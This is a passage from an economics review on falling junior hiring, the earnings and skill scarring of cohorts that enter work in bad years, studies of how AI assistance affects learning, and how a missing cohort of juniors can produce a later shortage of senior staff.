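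This is the most direct evidence against AI use itself as the cause of the early decline, but the comparison has limits. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them for work, although only 7% used them daily. The data also end in December 2024, before much of the decline recorded in Sweden and the United States. An employer that expects to automate work later may stop hiring before it adopts anything, which would reduce junior hiring at both kinds of workplace.

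Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted AI, but those firms had advertised for people to build AI into their work, a much larger step than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. Such firms may reorganise jobs in ways that most Danish workplaces had not yet tried.

### What would separate the explanations

In nearly all these explanations, employers hire fewer beginners but keep most of their experienced staff. The explanations differ on where junior hiring would fall most and what would bring it back.

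| Explanation | Where junior hiring should fall most | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces beginners' tasks | Jobs that AI can do, on site or remote, at firms that use it | New tasks for beginners |
| Remote work makes training harder | Jobs done from home, whatever AI can do | More time in the office, or better training at a distance |
| High interest rates | Firms that rely on borrowing or on distant profits | Lower rates |
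| A general hiring slump | Jobs that people enter late, after long study | More workers changing jobs |

The response also depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler think firms can solve the problems of remote work by managing beginners better, whereas replacement by AI might call for wage subsidies or tax changes.

Researchers can't settle the question with national totals, because several of these changes happened at once in the same occupations. Meng and Chen call for records that link each employer's decisions about recruitment, replacement, contracts and separations to its use of AI, measured before it made those decisions. The records would also need to include each employer's remote-work policy. Researchers could then compare firms that had the same remote-work policy but adopted AI at different times. They could also compare firms that used AI in the same way but brought beginners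 back to the office at different times.

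## Do cohorts who enter in bad years recover their earnings?

People who start work in a recession usually earn less than those who start in a better year, and most of the gap closes within 10 to 15 years. Economists call a lasting loss of earnings, employment or skill from a bad start *scarring*. They know much more about scarring from recessions than from automation, because they have decades of data on people who started work in several past recessions.

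### Comparing lucky and unlucky cohorts

A *cohort* here is everyone who enters the labour market in the same year. Comparing the American cohorts of 2007 and 2009 would mix the effect of the recession with everything else that changed in those two years. Most studies therefore compare regions of the same country.

In two invented states, unemployment is 5% when a first cohort graduates. When a second cohort graduates, unemployment is 9% in state A and 6% in state B. The second cohort's first-year earnings are 9% below the first cohort's in A and 3% below in B. Unemployment rose by three more points in A than in B, and earnings fell by six more, so each extra point of unemployment lowered earnings by 2%. Five years into their careers, the second cohort earns 4% less than the first in A and 1% less in B. The difference between the states is now three points, or 1% of earnings for each extra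 point of unemployment, so half of the initial effect has faded.

Real studies make this comparison for many states and years at once:

earnings = usual earnings at that stage + βₑ × unemployment rate at entry + state effect + year effect

βₑ is the cost of one extra point of unemployment at entry, *e* years later. The state effect removes permanent differences between states, and the year effect removes changes that affect the whole country.

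People who enter in a recession often face a weak labour market for several more years, and the equation above includes the effect of those later years. Researchers can isolate the effect of the first year by adding the current unemployment rate to the equation. In a 2020 review of this research, *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, von Wachter concludes that the lasting losses come mainly from conditions at entry.

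By contrast, Pavlova (2026) finds in *Graduates in a Cycle* that unemployment in the graduation year no longer has a statistically significant effect on American graduates once the estimates include unemployment in the two years after graduation. If Pavlova is right, a quick economic recovery would spare a cohort much of the damage.

### Graduates who delay or move

Students can respond to a recession by staying at university for another year, and graduates can move to a state with more jobs. If the most able are best at avoiding a weak job market in these ways, the people who enter in the worst places and years would have earned less anyway, so comparing them with other entrants overstates the lasting loss of earnings. The comparison understates the loss if people of all abilities avoid weak job markets equally.

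The usual remedy is to use the conditions people would normally have faced at graduation. In *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, Kahn (2010) used people's year of birth to predict when they would graduate, and the state they had lived in when young to predict where. Someone born in 1960 would normally graduate in 1982, so the analysis uses unemployment in 1982 even if that person stayed at university until 1984.

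Schwandt and von Wachter (2018), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, used large American surveys that don't record where or when people started work. They therefore gave everyone born in the same state and year an average unemployment rate, weighted by where such people usually live and when they usually leave education. Their example is people born in California in 1980. Suppose 60% finish their education at 18 and 40% at 22, and that 20% live in Nevada by 18 and 25% by 22. The unemployment rate for this group is then:

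48% × California in 1998 + 12% × Nevada in 1998 + 30% × California in 2002 + 10% × Nevada in 2002

The weights come from long-run averages, so a cohort can't change the rate assigned to it by moving away or staying in education. A simpler method that didn't adjust for these choices gave very similar results, which suggests that delayed entry and migration explain little of the lasting loss of earnings.

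Their estimates probably understate the total loss, because they leave out people with no earnings. High unemployment at entry temporarily increases the number of such people, especially among the less educated.

### How large the losses are

The main studies differ in whom they follow and how they measure a recession. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2006; final version 2012) links Canadian university records to graduates' later earnings and employers. *Cashier or Consultant?* (Altonji, Kahn and Speer, 2016) compares American graduates in different subjects. *To Shape the Future* (Brunner and Kuhn, 2009) uses Austrian social security records for men with vocational training. *The Lost Generation?* (Rothstein, 2020) examines both whether American graduates had jobs and what they earned.

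| Study | Country and group | Initial loss | Loss per point of unemployment | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | US, white male graduates of 1979–89 | 6–7% of wages for a one-point rise | 6–7% | Not within the two decades studied |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Canada, graduates, followed from 1982 to 1999 | 9% of earnings for a five-point rise | 1.8% | Half in 5 years, all in 10 |
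| Altonji and colleagues | US, graduates of 1974–2011 | 10% of earnings for a four-point rise | 2.5% | Mostly within a few years, with a small lasting effect on wages |
| Schwandt and von Wachter | US, all entrants of 1976–2015 | 11% of earnings for a three-point rise | 3.8% | 2.6% still missing after 10 years, then fades |
| Brunner and Kuhn | Austria, men with vocational training, entering 1978–2000 | 6.2% of wages | Unclear | 1.5% still missing after 5 years |
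| Rothstein | US, graduates, including those who entered after 2005 | Wages about 2% lower for 2009 entrants, averaged over their careers so far | Not comparable | 10 years for wages, no recovery for employment |

The Austrian figures are hard to compare with the others because Brunner and Kuhn call them elasticities. An elasticity normally measures the response to a proportional change in unemployment, such as a rise from 5% to 5.5%, rather than to a rise of one percentage point.

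Kahn's estimate, 6% to 7%, is by far the largest. It comes from a working paper, as reported in The New Republic's *What's the Cost of Graduating in 2009?*, and is based on the national unemployment rate, which makes it harder to separate the effects of a recession from other changes in the same years. Oreopoulos and colleagues also point out that an early version of Kahn's study followed just over 500 men who graduated around a single major recession.

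The small sample is probably not the whole explanation, though. *A Lost Generation?* (Dahl, DeLeire and Schwabish, 2013) used official earnings records for a large sample of Americans who graduated between 1979 and 1994, and also found large initial losses, of 4% to 7% for men for each percentage point of unemployment. Both studies cover people who graduated around the deep recession of the early 1980s.

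Von Wachter estimates that an average entrant in a typical recession, when unemployment rises by three or four percentage points, initially loses about 10% to 15% of earnings. Established workers lose much less. In Canada, the losses were small for anyone who had been working for at least two years when unemployment rose. Someone who graduated in 1980 was therefore much less exposed to the recession of the early 1980s than someone who graduated in 1982.

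Altonji and colleagues found that the 2007–09 recession reduced new graduates' early earnings much more than earlier recessions would have predicted for a downturn of its size, partly because demand for graduates had become more sensitive to the business cycle.

### Jobs that don't come back

Wages and employment may recover differently. Von Wachter reports that the effect of entering in a bad year on employment generally disappears after four or five years, while hourly wages take much longer to catch up. Rothstein finds the reverse for American graduates. The effect of high unemployment at entry on their wages had faded by the tenth year, but they remained less likely to have a job throughout their careers.

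The studies cover different people, and Rothstein's estimate of the permanent effect relies on each cohort's average across all the ages at which its members were surveyed. This average depends on correctly separating the effects of age, calendar year and cohort, which is difficult for people surveyed only when young.

Rothstein also found a fall in graduate employment that scarring can't fully explain. The 2010 cohort's employment rate has been about two percentage points lower than expected from earlier cohorts and the state of the economy. Scarring of the size seen after earlier recessions accounts for only about half of the shortfall among people who entered between 2009 and 2012. The decline began with those who entered around 2005, before the recession, and continued among those who entered after it. Employment among 2015 entrants was three points below the earlier trend, even though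 they started work in a strong labour market.

These later cohorts earned higher wages than past patterns would suggest, so employers did not seem to value the graduates they hired any less. Rothstein doubts that outdated skills were the cause, because new graduates have the most recent training. The evidence would fit better with a labour market in which fewer people change jobs and those already employed have a greater advantage over outsiders.

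### Adding up the loss

A loss that fades can still be expensive. If it shrinks in a straight line, the total is the area of a triangle:

total loss = ½ × initial loss × years to recovery

In Canada, the initial loss is 9% and disappears after ten years. If it shrinks evenly over that time, the total loss is 45% of one year's pay, or $22,500 on a constant salary of $50,000.

Von Wachter notes that average earnings roughly double in the first ten years of a career. The later percentage losses therefore apply to larger salaries. If that growth is steady, the same loss adds up to 60% of the first year's pay. Discounting future earnings by 5% a year reduces this to about 50%.

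Von Wachter makes a similar calculation from the American estimates for a severe recession, in which unemployment rises by five percentage points. Entrants lose on average 9% of their total discounted earnings over their first ten years, or about three quarters of an average year's pay. College graduates lose 5%, or about 40% of a year's pay, while the least educated lose 13%, or about a full year's pay.

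Lost earnings leave out stress and poor health, and may overstate the harm if people get help from their families or the state. Borgschulte and Martorell avoided some of these problems by studying American soldiers who were deciding whether to re-enlist. The soldiers were willing to give up 5% to 7.5% of their earnings to avoid returning to civilian life in a recession of the same size.

### Recovery through better employers

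Much of the initial loss comes from where people find their first job. High-paying firms cut their hiring in recessions, so more graduates start at smaller firms that pay less. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that worse first employers explained 30% to 40% of the initial loss in Canada, or about three of the nine percentage points.

Graduates who entered the job market in a recession recovered their earnings in two stages. For about five years, they changed employers more often than other graduates and moved to better-paying firms. Once the quality of their employers had largely caught up, the rest of the recovery came from pay rises at the firms where they stayed.

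Job searching alone would probably close the gap faster than this. According to von Wachter, people recover in three or four years in standard models, where workers receive offers at a realistic rate and take the better ones. Oreopoulos and colleagues therefore add two features to their model that slow the recovery. Workers build up skills specific to their firm, so those who reach a good employer late have fewer of these skills than colleagues who started there. Searching also becomes harder with age, perhaps because people marry, buy homes and have children, so some stop before they have caught up.

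A competing explanation, modelled by Gibbons and Waldman in 2006, is that people who start work in a recession begin in lower-level jobs, where they learn skills that are less useful after promotion. Kahn's results fit this explanation better, because the recession graduates Kahn studied were in lower-level occupations and had stayed slightly longer with their employers. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll*, Kahn suggests that when these graduates enter their chosen field, they are behind people who have been building skills in it all along. The article reports that they still earned 2.5% less after 15 years.

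Whichever explanation is right, earnings recover only if employers are hiring again a few years later. The average American has about seven employers in the first ten years of work. When people change jobs less often, those who started badly have fewer chances to move up.

### Who recovers least

The Canadian graduates with the best prospects, judging by their university, subject and degree, recovered quickly, while those with the worst prospects could remain at lower-paying firms permanently. Altonji and colleagues also found that American graduates in high-paying subjects lost less than others, although an earlier version of their paper reports that the differences between subjects were much smaller in the 2007–09 recession.

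Less educated people generally lose more than graduates. In Schwandt and von Wachter's data, the effect was about twice as large for people who left education after high school as for college graduates, and it lasted longer. Losses were also especially large for non-white workers and people who had not finished high school, partly because they spent more weeks out of work. Moving to another region helps graduates recover, but it doesn't seem to help less educated people in the same way.

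Pavlova finds a similar divide among graduates. Recessions lead more people to go to college, so Pavlova separated those who had enrolled when unemployment was low from those who had enrolled when it was high:

| Unemployment at enrolment | First-year earnings lost per point of unemployment at graduation | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.7% | Up to three years |
| High | 2.8% | More than a decade |

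Pavlova attributes the lasting earnings losses to students who would not have gone to college in a better year. Cohorts that enrolled in recessions had lower grades and test scores on average, and more of their students came from poorer families. But when Pavlova measured labour market conditions over the first few years after graduation, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

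Education does not always protect people. In Austria, white-collar workers had large, lasting losses, while blue-collar workers' losses were smaller and faded quickly. Brunner and Kuhn suggest that formal pay scales and career paths are more common in white-collar work. If a firm fills its higher jobs mainly by promotion, people who miss the entry level have few later chances to join.

The same problem can affect even the most highly qualified people. Studies by Paul Oyer found that when the market was weak, new Stanford MBAs were less likely to enter investment banking and new economics PhDs were less likely to get academic jobs. The effect on both groups' choice of career was permanent.

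### Losses that return in middle age

Most studies stop after 10 or 15 years, when the earnings gap has nearly closed. In *Life-Cycle Impacts of Graduating in a Recession*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2023) followed Americans who entered the labour market around the 1982 recession until they were 50. The initial gap had shrunk by about two thirds by their 30s, but it widened again in their 40s. By 50, they earned about 1% less for each extra percentage point of unemployment at entry.

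At that rate, a recession that raised unemployment by four points would leave a gap of 4%. If the gap grew steadily from zero at age 40 to 4% at age 50, workers would lose another 20% of one year's pay, nearly half the early loss in the Canadian example.

People who entered the labor market in the recession also had worse health in middle age. More of them died of heart disease, liver disease, lung cancer and drug overdoses, and more received disability benefits. Those who entered in 1982 faced unemployment 3.9 points higher than usual. If the effect on mortality continues for the rest of their lives, it will shorten their life expectancy by six to nine months. They also divorced more often and had smaller families.

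Poor health can reduce earnings, and low earnings can damage health, so it is hard to tell which came first. Job loss may also contribute, because someone who took years to reach a good employer has less seniority there and may be among the first laid off in a later recession. These results come from cohorts around a single recession, so people who started work in 2009 may not have the same experience.

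### Japan's employment ice age

Japan is the best-known case of firms protecting existing staff by taking on fewer beginners. Large Japanese firms traditionally hired most of their permanent staff straight from school or university, all at the same time of year, and kept them until retirement. After the stock and property bubble collapsed at the start of the 1990s, many firms cut or stopped this annual intake. According to *Retirement Crisis Facing Graduates of Japan’s Lost Decades*, the share of job-seeking school leavers and graduates who found work fell by more than ten percentage points between 1992 and 1995. National unemployment rose from 2.2% in 1992 to 5.4% in 2002.

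The Japanese call the period from 1993 to 2004 the *employment ice age*. According to The Japan Times (2025), about 17 million people entered the labour market in those years.

*Long-Term Effects of a Recession at Labor Market Entry* (Genda, Kondo and Ohta, 2010) compares men in Japan and the United States. Japanese law encouraged firms to cut hiring first. According to a 2007 version of the paper, courts expected employers to make every effort to avoid dismissing *regular* employees, who work full-time on contracts with no end date, including by ending temporary contracts and suspending recruitment.

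Young people who did not get a regular job often took part-time or temporary work and found it hard to move up. High schools matched their students directly with employers, and many firms reserved openings for people about to graduate, so those who had already left school had to look elsewhere.

Employers also came to see the lack of a regular job as a bad sign. Suppose 10 out of 100 school leavers fail to get a regular job in a good year, and 30 fail in a bad year. Twenty of those 30 would have been hired in a good year, but an employer can't tell which 20 without spending money on interviews and tests. It is cheaper to hire someone who already has a regular job or is about to leave school.

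Genda and colleagues found that high unemployment at entry had strong and lasting effects on the earnings of less educated men in Japan, but only temporary effects in the United States. According to the Japan Economic Foundation, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered earnings by 6% to 7% over the next 12 years for Japanese men who started work straight after high school. A substantial part of this loss came from the lack of regular jobs. The effects on more educated men were fairly similar in the two countries.

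The difference between the countries may be smaller than these results suggest. Schwandt and von Wachter used a larger sample and found lasting losses among less educated Americans as well. Better data might also show larger lasting losses in Japan.

Kondo (2023), in *Scars of the Job Market "Ice-Age"*, repeated the Japanese analysis with people who had started work more recently. The table shows the effect, in log points, of each percentage point of unemployment at entry on the yearly income of men with a high school education.

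| Years since entry | Entered 1984–2004 | Entered 1993–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | −0.096 | −0.026 |
| 4–6 | −0.078 | −0.013 |
| 7–9 | −0.054 | +0.019 |
| 10–12 | −0.036 | +0.045 |

The older group had large losses that faded slowly. None of the losses in the newer group is statistically significant, and the gain in the last row may be an artefact of how the method handles regional trends.

After 15 years, the ice-age cohorts still earned less than people who had started during the bubble. But men who started between 2005 and 2009, when hiring had improved, earned little more than those who had started at the worst point of the ice age. Kondo suggests that the long slump may have permanently worsened young men's opportunities. If so, some of the earnings loss that seems specific to the ice-age cohorts was the start of a lasting change that also affected later cohorts.

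Kondo also suggests that scars may have weakened because young people change jobs more often. In the mid-2000s, many firms began to let people who had graduated one to three years earlier apply for new-graduate jobs, which gave another chance to those who had missed out.

Many members of the ice-age generation, now in their 40s and 50s, still have insecure work. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that non-regular workers earn about 70% of regular employees' hourly pay. It also reports that companies have begun to recruit and train people from this generation to fill age gaps in their staff. A firm that hires almost everyone at 18 or 22 and cuts its intake for a decade will have few people in their mid-40s twenty years later.

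Japanese firms have become more willing to hire experienced people. A survey described in *Midcareer Hiring Boom Shakes Up Japan’s Job Market* found that 79.5% had hired or were hiring mid-career staff between October 2023 and March 2024, compared with 59.9% ten years earlier. The shrinking working-age population would have led them to do this even without the ice age. Those shut out of jobs during the ice age may also benefit less than others. HR Asia reports that about 30% of that generation get a pay rise when they change jobs, compared with 40% of workers in their 20s and 30s.

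### If the entry route closes for good

All the main estimates of scarring come from temporary falls in hiring. People recovered largely because good employers started recruiting again while these workers were still young enough to change jobs. A newly trained translator could wait for hiring to pick up after a recession, but waiting wouldn't help if software had permanently replaced junior posts.

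A small permanent loss can cost more than a large temporary one. The 9% loss that fades over ten years costs 45% of a year's pay. A 2% loss that lasts for a 40-year career costs 80% of a year's pay, before accounting for pay growth and discounting, and a permanent 9% loss would cost more than three and a half years' pay.

The loss could also be smaller than in a recession, because automation may close one route into work while others stay open. This seems to have happened when American telephone exchanges and German factories hired fewer young people. Those who have just spent years training for the affected occupation have more to lose than those who have not yet chosen a trade.

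The standard method would miss much of a permanent nationwide change. It compares regions with different unemployment rates at entry, and its year effects remove anything that affects all regions equally. If AI reduced starting opportunities equally in every American state, comparing states by unemployment at entry would not reveal the damage. The unexplained fall in graduate employment that Rothstein found and the lack of recovery after Japan's ice age are closer parallels to such a change, because in both cases later cohorts did worse even when the economy had improved.

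It's too early to measure long-term earnings losses among people who have started work since ChatGPT appeared. Pavlova's estimates use earnings data up to 2024 but cover only people who graduated by 2019, and those who graduated in 2023 won't have ten years of earnings until 2033. The American payroll data show no clear link between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay, but this finding covers only people who were hired, and those who were not would be the most likely to have lasting losses.

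## Do those cohorts recover the skills they missed?

A person's pay can recover even if their skills don't. Suppose high-paying employers pay a fully trained worker $50,000 a year and low-paying employers pay the same worker $44,000. Someone who starts at a low-paying employer and ends up 5% less skilled earns $41,800. Moving to a high-paying employer raises this to $47,500, which closes about 70% of the gap with a fully trained worker there, even though the person has learned nothing new. The opposite also happens when a junior learns a great deal at a firm that doesn't pay more for added skill.

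Most studies of people who started work in bad years measure only pay, so they can't show how much of the recovery that von Wachter describes comes from catching up on skills and how much from finding a better employer. Separating the two requires testing people's skills directly.

### Test scores decades later

*The Effect of Labor Market Conditions at Entry on Workers' Long-Term Skills* (Arellano-Bover, 2022) uses the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests numeracy and literacy with practical problems such as totalling receipts. The study covers 37,160 employed people aged 36 to 59 in 19 countries, including Chile, Germany, Japan, Spain, Turkey and the UK. It leaves out the United States, whose public data give ages only in ranges.

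These countries had their slumps at different times, so Arellano-Bover could compare people of the same age who had faced different job markets when young. An unemployment rate of 8% is low for Spain but very high for Japan, so the analysis measures unemployment against each country's own history:

test score = β × average unemployment at ages 18–25 + country effect + age effect + the country's own age trend

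The country and age effects work like the state and year effects in the earnings studies. The last term controls for gradual changes within a country, such as improvements in its schools.

In a 2020 version of the paper, Arellano-Bover found that a one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 25 lowered numeracy at ages 36 to 59 by 10% to 14% of a standard deviation. That would move someone from the 50th percentile in numeracy to about the 45th. The fall in literacy was smaller and less certain. Unemployment at ages 26 to 35 had a much weaker and statistically insignificant effect on numeracy, so the first years of work seem to matter most.

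Numeracy fell even though high unemployment in their late teens led more people to continue their education. Because of this extra education, the fall in the average probably understates how much learning the others missed at work. Suppose 30 out of 100 young people study in a good year and later score 300 on the test, while 70 go straight to work and score 270. The average is 279. In a bad year, 33 study and 67 go to work, where they learn less and score 262. The average falls by only 4.5 points, although those who went to work score 8 points lower.

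The losses were about 26% to 36% larger than average among people whose parents had little education, and they were statistically significant only in this group. These people may have been less able to afford to spend the slump at university.

A lasting loss of skill should also reduce pay, but the reduction may be too small for most earnings studies to detect. Hanushek and colleagues (2015), using the same survey, found that people who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned about 18% more. If skill accounted for that whole difference, a loss of 10% to 14% of a standard deviation would lower pay by about 2%.

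The result assumes that the cohorts who faced high unemployment did not differ in other ways that affected their skills. If governments cut spending on universities in those years, for example, some of the loss would have come from worse teaching. Arellano-Bover checked whether high unemployment led many people to emigrate and found no sign of it. The test also covers only general skills, so it can't show whether people ever learned job-specific ones, such as an accountant's ability to spot a suspicious invoice.

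### Some first employers teach more than others

Arellano-Bover suggests that in a bad year, fewer beginners start at the firms that would teach them the most. Large firms tend to offer more training, and they take on fewer beginners in a recession.

Germany tested the same people in 2012 and again in 2015, so Arellano-Bover could see whose scores had improved. Eighteen-year-olds at firms with more than 1,000 employees gained about 21 more points in numeracy than those with the same initial score at firms with ten or fewer. The estimated advantage shrank by about 0.9 points with each year of age and disappeared by the early 40s. Literacy gains did not clearly differ by firm size.

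On these figures, firm size could explain part of the long-term loss but probably not all of it. If a slump moved 10 out of 100 beginners from the largest firms to the smallest, and each gained 20 fewer points, the cohort's average would fall by 2 points. The main estimates of the fall are about 5 to 7 points.

Large firms may also attract young people who would have improved quickly anywhere. *Career Consequences of Firm Heterogeneity for Young Workers* (Arellano-Bover, 2024), a study of Spain, addresses this problem by using differences in which employers were hiring when people started work. Suppose unemployment is 15% in two different years, but large firms do 40% of the hiring in one year and 25% in the other. More beginners will start at large firms in the first year, whatever their ability. The study found that starting at a larger firm substantially raised lifetime income. This fits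 the idea that large firms teach more, but the study measured pay rather than skill.

Size is only a rough guide to how much a firm teaches. Arellano-Bover and Fernando Saltiel found that a year of experience raised later pay much more if people gained it at certain groups of firms, but that the firms' observable characteristics predicted little of this difference. Experience at those firms also raised pay more for people who had lost their jobs and started again elsewhere with no seniority, which suggests they took skills with them. A beginner with two job offers would therefore find it hard to tell which firm teaches more.

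### What juniors learn from colleagues

*Learning from Coworkers* (Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg, 2021) used German records from 1999 to 2010 to compare workers with similar pay, age, education and occupation whose colleagues earned different amounts. If a worker's colleagues in the same occupation earned 10% more on average, the worker's own pay was about 0.7% higher a year later and 2% higher after ten years.

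The economists' estimates imply that doubling colleagues' pay has an effect of about 5% after one year and 16% after ten. The economists describe the effect as almost 7% and 21%, but they estimated the relationship in logarithms and converted it incorrectly.

Colleagues who earned more than the worker mattered about three to five times as much as those who earned less, which fits the idea that people learn mainly from those who know more. The link with better-paid colleagues was strongest among the youngest tenth of workers and close to zero among the oldest tenth.

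The link was nearly as strong among people who lost their jobs in a mass layoff and then found work elsewhere. At least some of the gain therefore went with the worker, and didn't come only from firms with well-paid staff giving everyone larger pay rises. But young people with better prospects may also have been better at getting into good teams.

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) observed some of the teaching directly. They studied software engineers at a large American online retailer, where colleagues review and comment on each program before it goes live. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart.

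Engineers who sat with their whole team received 24% more comments on each program than those on divided teams. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed and everyone worked from home. From that change, the economists estimate that sitting together increased feedback by 18%. Young engineers and those new to the firm lost the most feedback.

The feedback seems to have taught lasting skills. When everyone worked from home and received similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their team were still about three percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug. The more months they had spent sitting together, the better their code was.

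This teaching reduced senior engineers' own output. While the offices were open, seniors who sat with their team wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the firm's main code than seniors on divided teams, a large difference given that engineers typically wrote about two a month. When the economists presented their results at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home but worried that this was because she was mentoring less. A firm that judges seniors by the number of programs they write will therefore tend to reward those who teach least.

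The better-taught engineers earned about the same at the firm as the others, but they were more likely to leave for a better job (1.2% a month during the closures, compared with 0.9%). Teaching them had reduced the output of the firm's senior staff, and other firms got part of the benefit.

### Learning while AI does part of the work

Juniors hired now often use AI for some of their tasks. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found in *Generative AI at Work* that this can help them learn. Their study covered 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI tool earlier than others. During chats, the tool suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour with the tool, more than twice the average gain. Agents with the tool and two months' experience performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience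 without it.

Agents who work faster with the tool may be relying on its answers without learning from them. To test whether agents had learned, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined software outages, which left them without suggestions for between a few minutes and a few hours. During outages, agents still solved more problems per hour than before they had the tool. Those who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely kept more of the improvement, although the agents who followed it closely may also have been keener to learn.

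Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, found that similar help could harm pupils' learning. In their trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, some practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. They scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They scored 127% higher in practice, and about the same in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

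In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The difference, about three quarters of a standard deviation, was largest on questions about finding errors.

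Quiz scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How the developer used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
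| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. More than half of the participants also had at least seven years' coding experience. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence of how professionals learn a new tool than of how beginners learn a job.

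### Why some people learn and others don't

The tools in these studies left people with different amounts of work to do. Support agents had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer, and on average they used only 38% of the suggestions. They also saw how the customer responded, and similar problems came up often. The programmers' assistant could finish the whole task, so its users ran into fewer errors, and Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned by fixing errors on their own. The Turkish trial supports this explanation, because pupils did worse in the exam only if the chatbot could give them the answers.

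The studies also measured different things. The outages showed whether agents could do their usual work without the tool after using it for weeks or months, while the quiz tested how well programmers understood a subject they had first encountered within the past hour. With more practice, the programmers might have caught up.

Newer studies outside the classroom also find signs of slower learning, though most can't establish the cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work generally improved more slowly. This was not true of members of teams for elite contests that ban AI, perhaps because those contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

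In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background could do data-science tasks with AI, but not after they lost access to it.

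AI may also change what juniors learn from colleagues. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior software developers, most participants described learning with AI as shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked seniors about things like syntax or which code library to use, because AI had already answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and software design.

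If juniors took their basic questions to a chatbot, seniors would have more time for their own work. But about half of the extra feedback that Emanuel and colleagues measured came from follow-up exchanges, and some of these might never happen.

Employers may not need juniors to learn everything that earlier beginners did. Programmers in the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they used AI, they read less documentation and learned fewer new programming languages, or learned them more superficially. They also reported getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. If AI is always available, forgetting a language's exact syntax may matter little. Being worse at finding errors would matter more as long as firms rely on people to check AI's output.

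### Surgical trainees who mostly watched

Juniors can also lose practice when a machine lets experts work without their help. The researcher Matthew Beane spent two years comparing robotic and conventional surgery at five hospitals, and conducted interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In conventional open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so trainees assist and do more as they improve.

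Surgical robots changed this by letting a surgeon at a console control the instruments without a trainee's help, so trainees spent much of the operation watching. In the 2019 study, Beane found that only a minority became competent with the robots, largely by going around the official training. They gave up some broader training to specialise early in robotic surgery, rehearsed with videos and simulators, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

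These trainees had posts at teaching hospitals, so a count of junior jobs would not have shown the problem. A law firm or software company could likewise keep hiring beginners while its senior staff use AI to do the work that beginners used to help with.

### People who started work after 2022

Researchers have not yet measured whether people who started work after 2022 are less skilled than earlier beginners were at the same stage. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the available data are poorly suited to the question. Records of AI use are extensive but don't show what users are learning, while experiments that measure learning are too small to represent the workforce.

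The OECD last ran its skills survey in 2022 and 2023, which was too early to show much effect. Someone who was 22 in 2023 will not reach 36, the youngest age in Arellano-Bover's analysis, until 2037. Researchers could get an earlier answer by testing juniors repeatedly during their first years at work, with and without AI. They would also have to test people of the same age who never got an entry-level job, because those people may have missed the most training.

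## What a missing cohort costs firms and the economy later

A firm that hires too few beginners will have too few experienced people some years later. The cost depends on how quickly it can train or hire replacements, and on whether it still needs as many experienced people by then. Recent models show how AI could lead to such a shortage. The oil industry and Britain's submarine builders both went years without renewing their skilled staff, with serious results.

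### From hiring freeze to shortage

In the model by Friebel and colleagues, a firm divides a fixed number of tasks between juniors and seniors. The number of seniors holds steady only if newly qualified juniors replace the seniors who leave, which fixes the long-run ratio:

juniors ÷ seniors = seniors' leaving rate ÷ (share of juniors who stay × share of those who qualify)

Suppose a fifth of juniors and a fifth of seniors leave each year, and a quarter of the remaining juniors become seniors. A firm with 100 seniors loses 20 of them a year. It needs 100 juniors to replace them, because 80 juniors stay and 20 of those become seniors, so the ratio of juniors to seniors is one. If a junior completes one task a year and a senior two, a firm with 300 tasks a year settles at 100 of each. It hires 40 juniors a year to replace the 20 who leave and the 20 who become seniors.

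AI then raises everyone's output by half, while the number of tasks stays at 300. The 100 seniors can now complete three tasks each, which leaves none for juniors. A year later, 20 seniors have left and nobody has qualified to replace them. The other 80 complete 240 tasks, so the firm needs 40 juniors for the remaining 60.

| Year | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
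| 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 72 | 56 |
| 4 | 69 | 62 |
| Long run | 67 | 67 |

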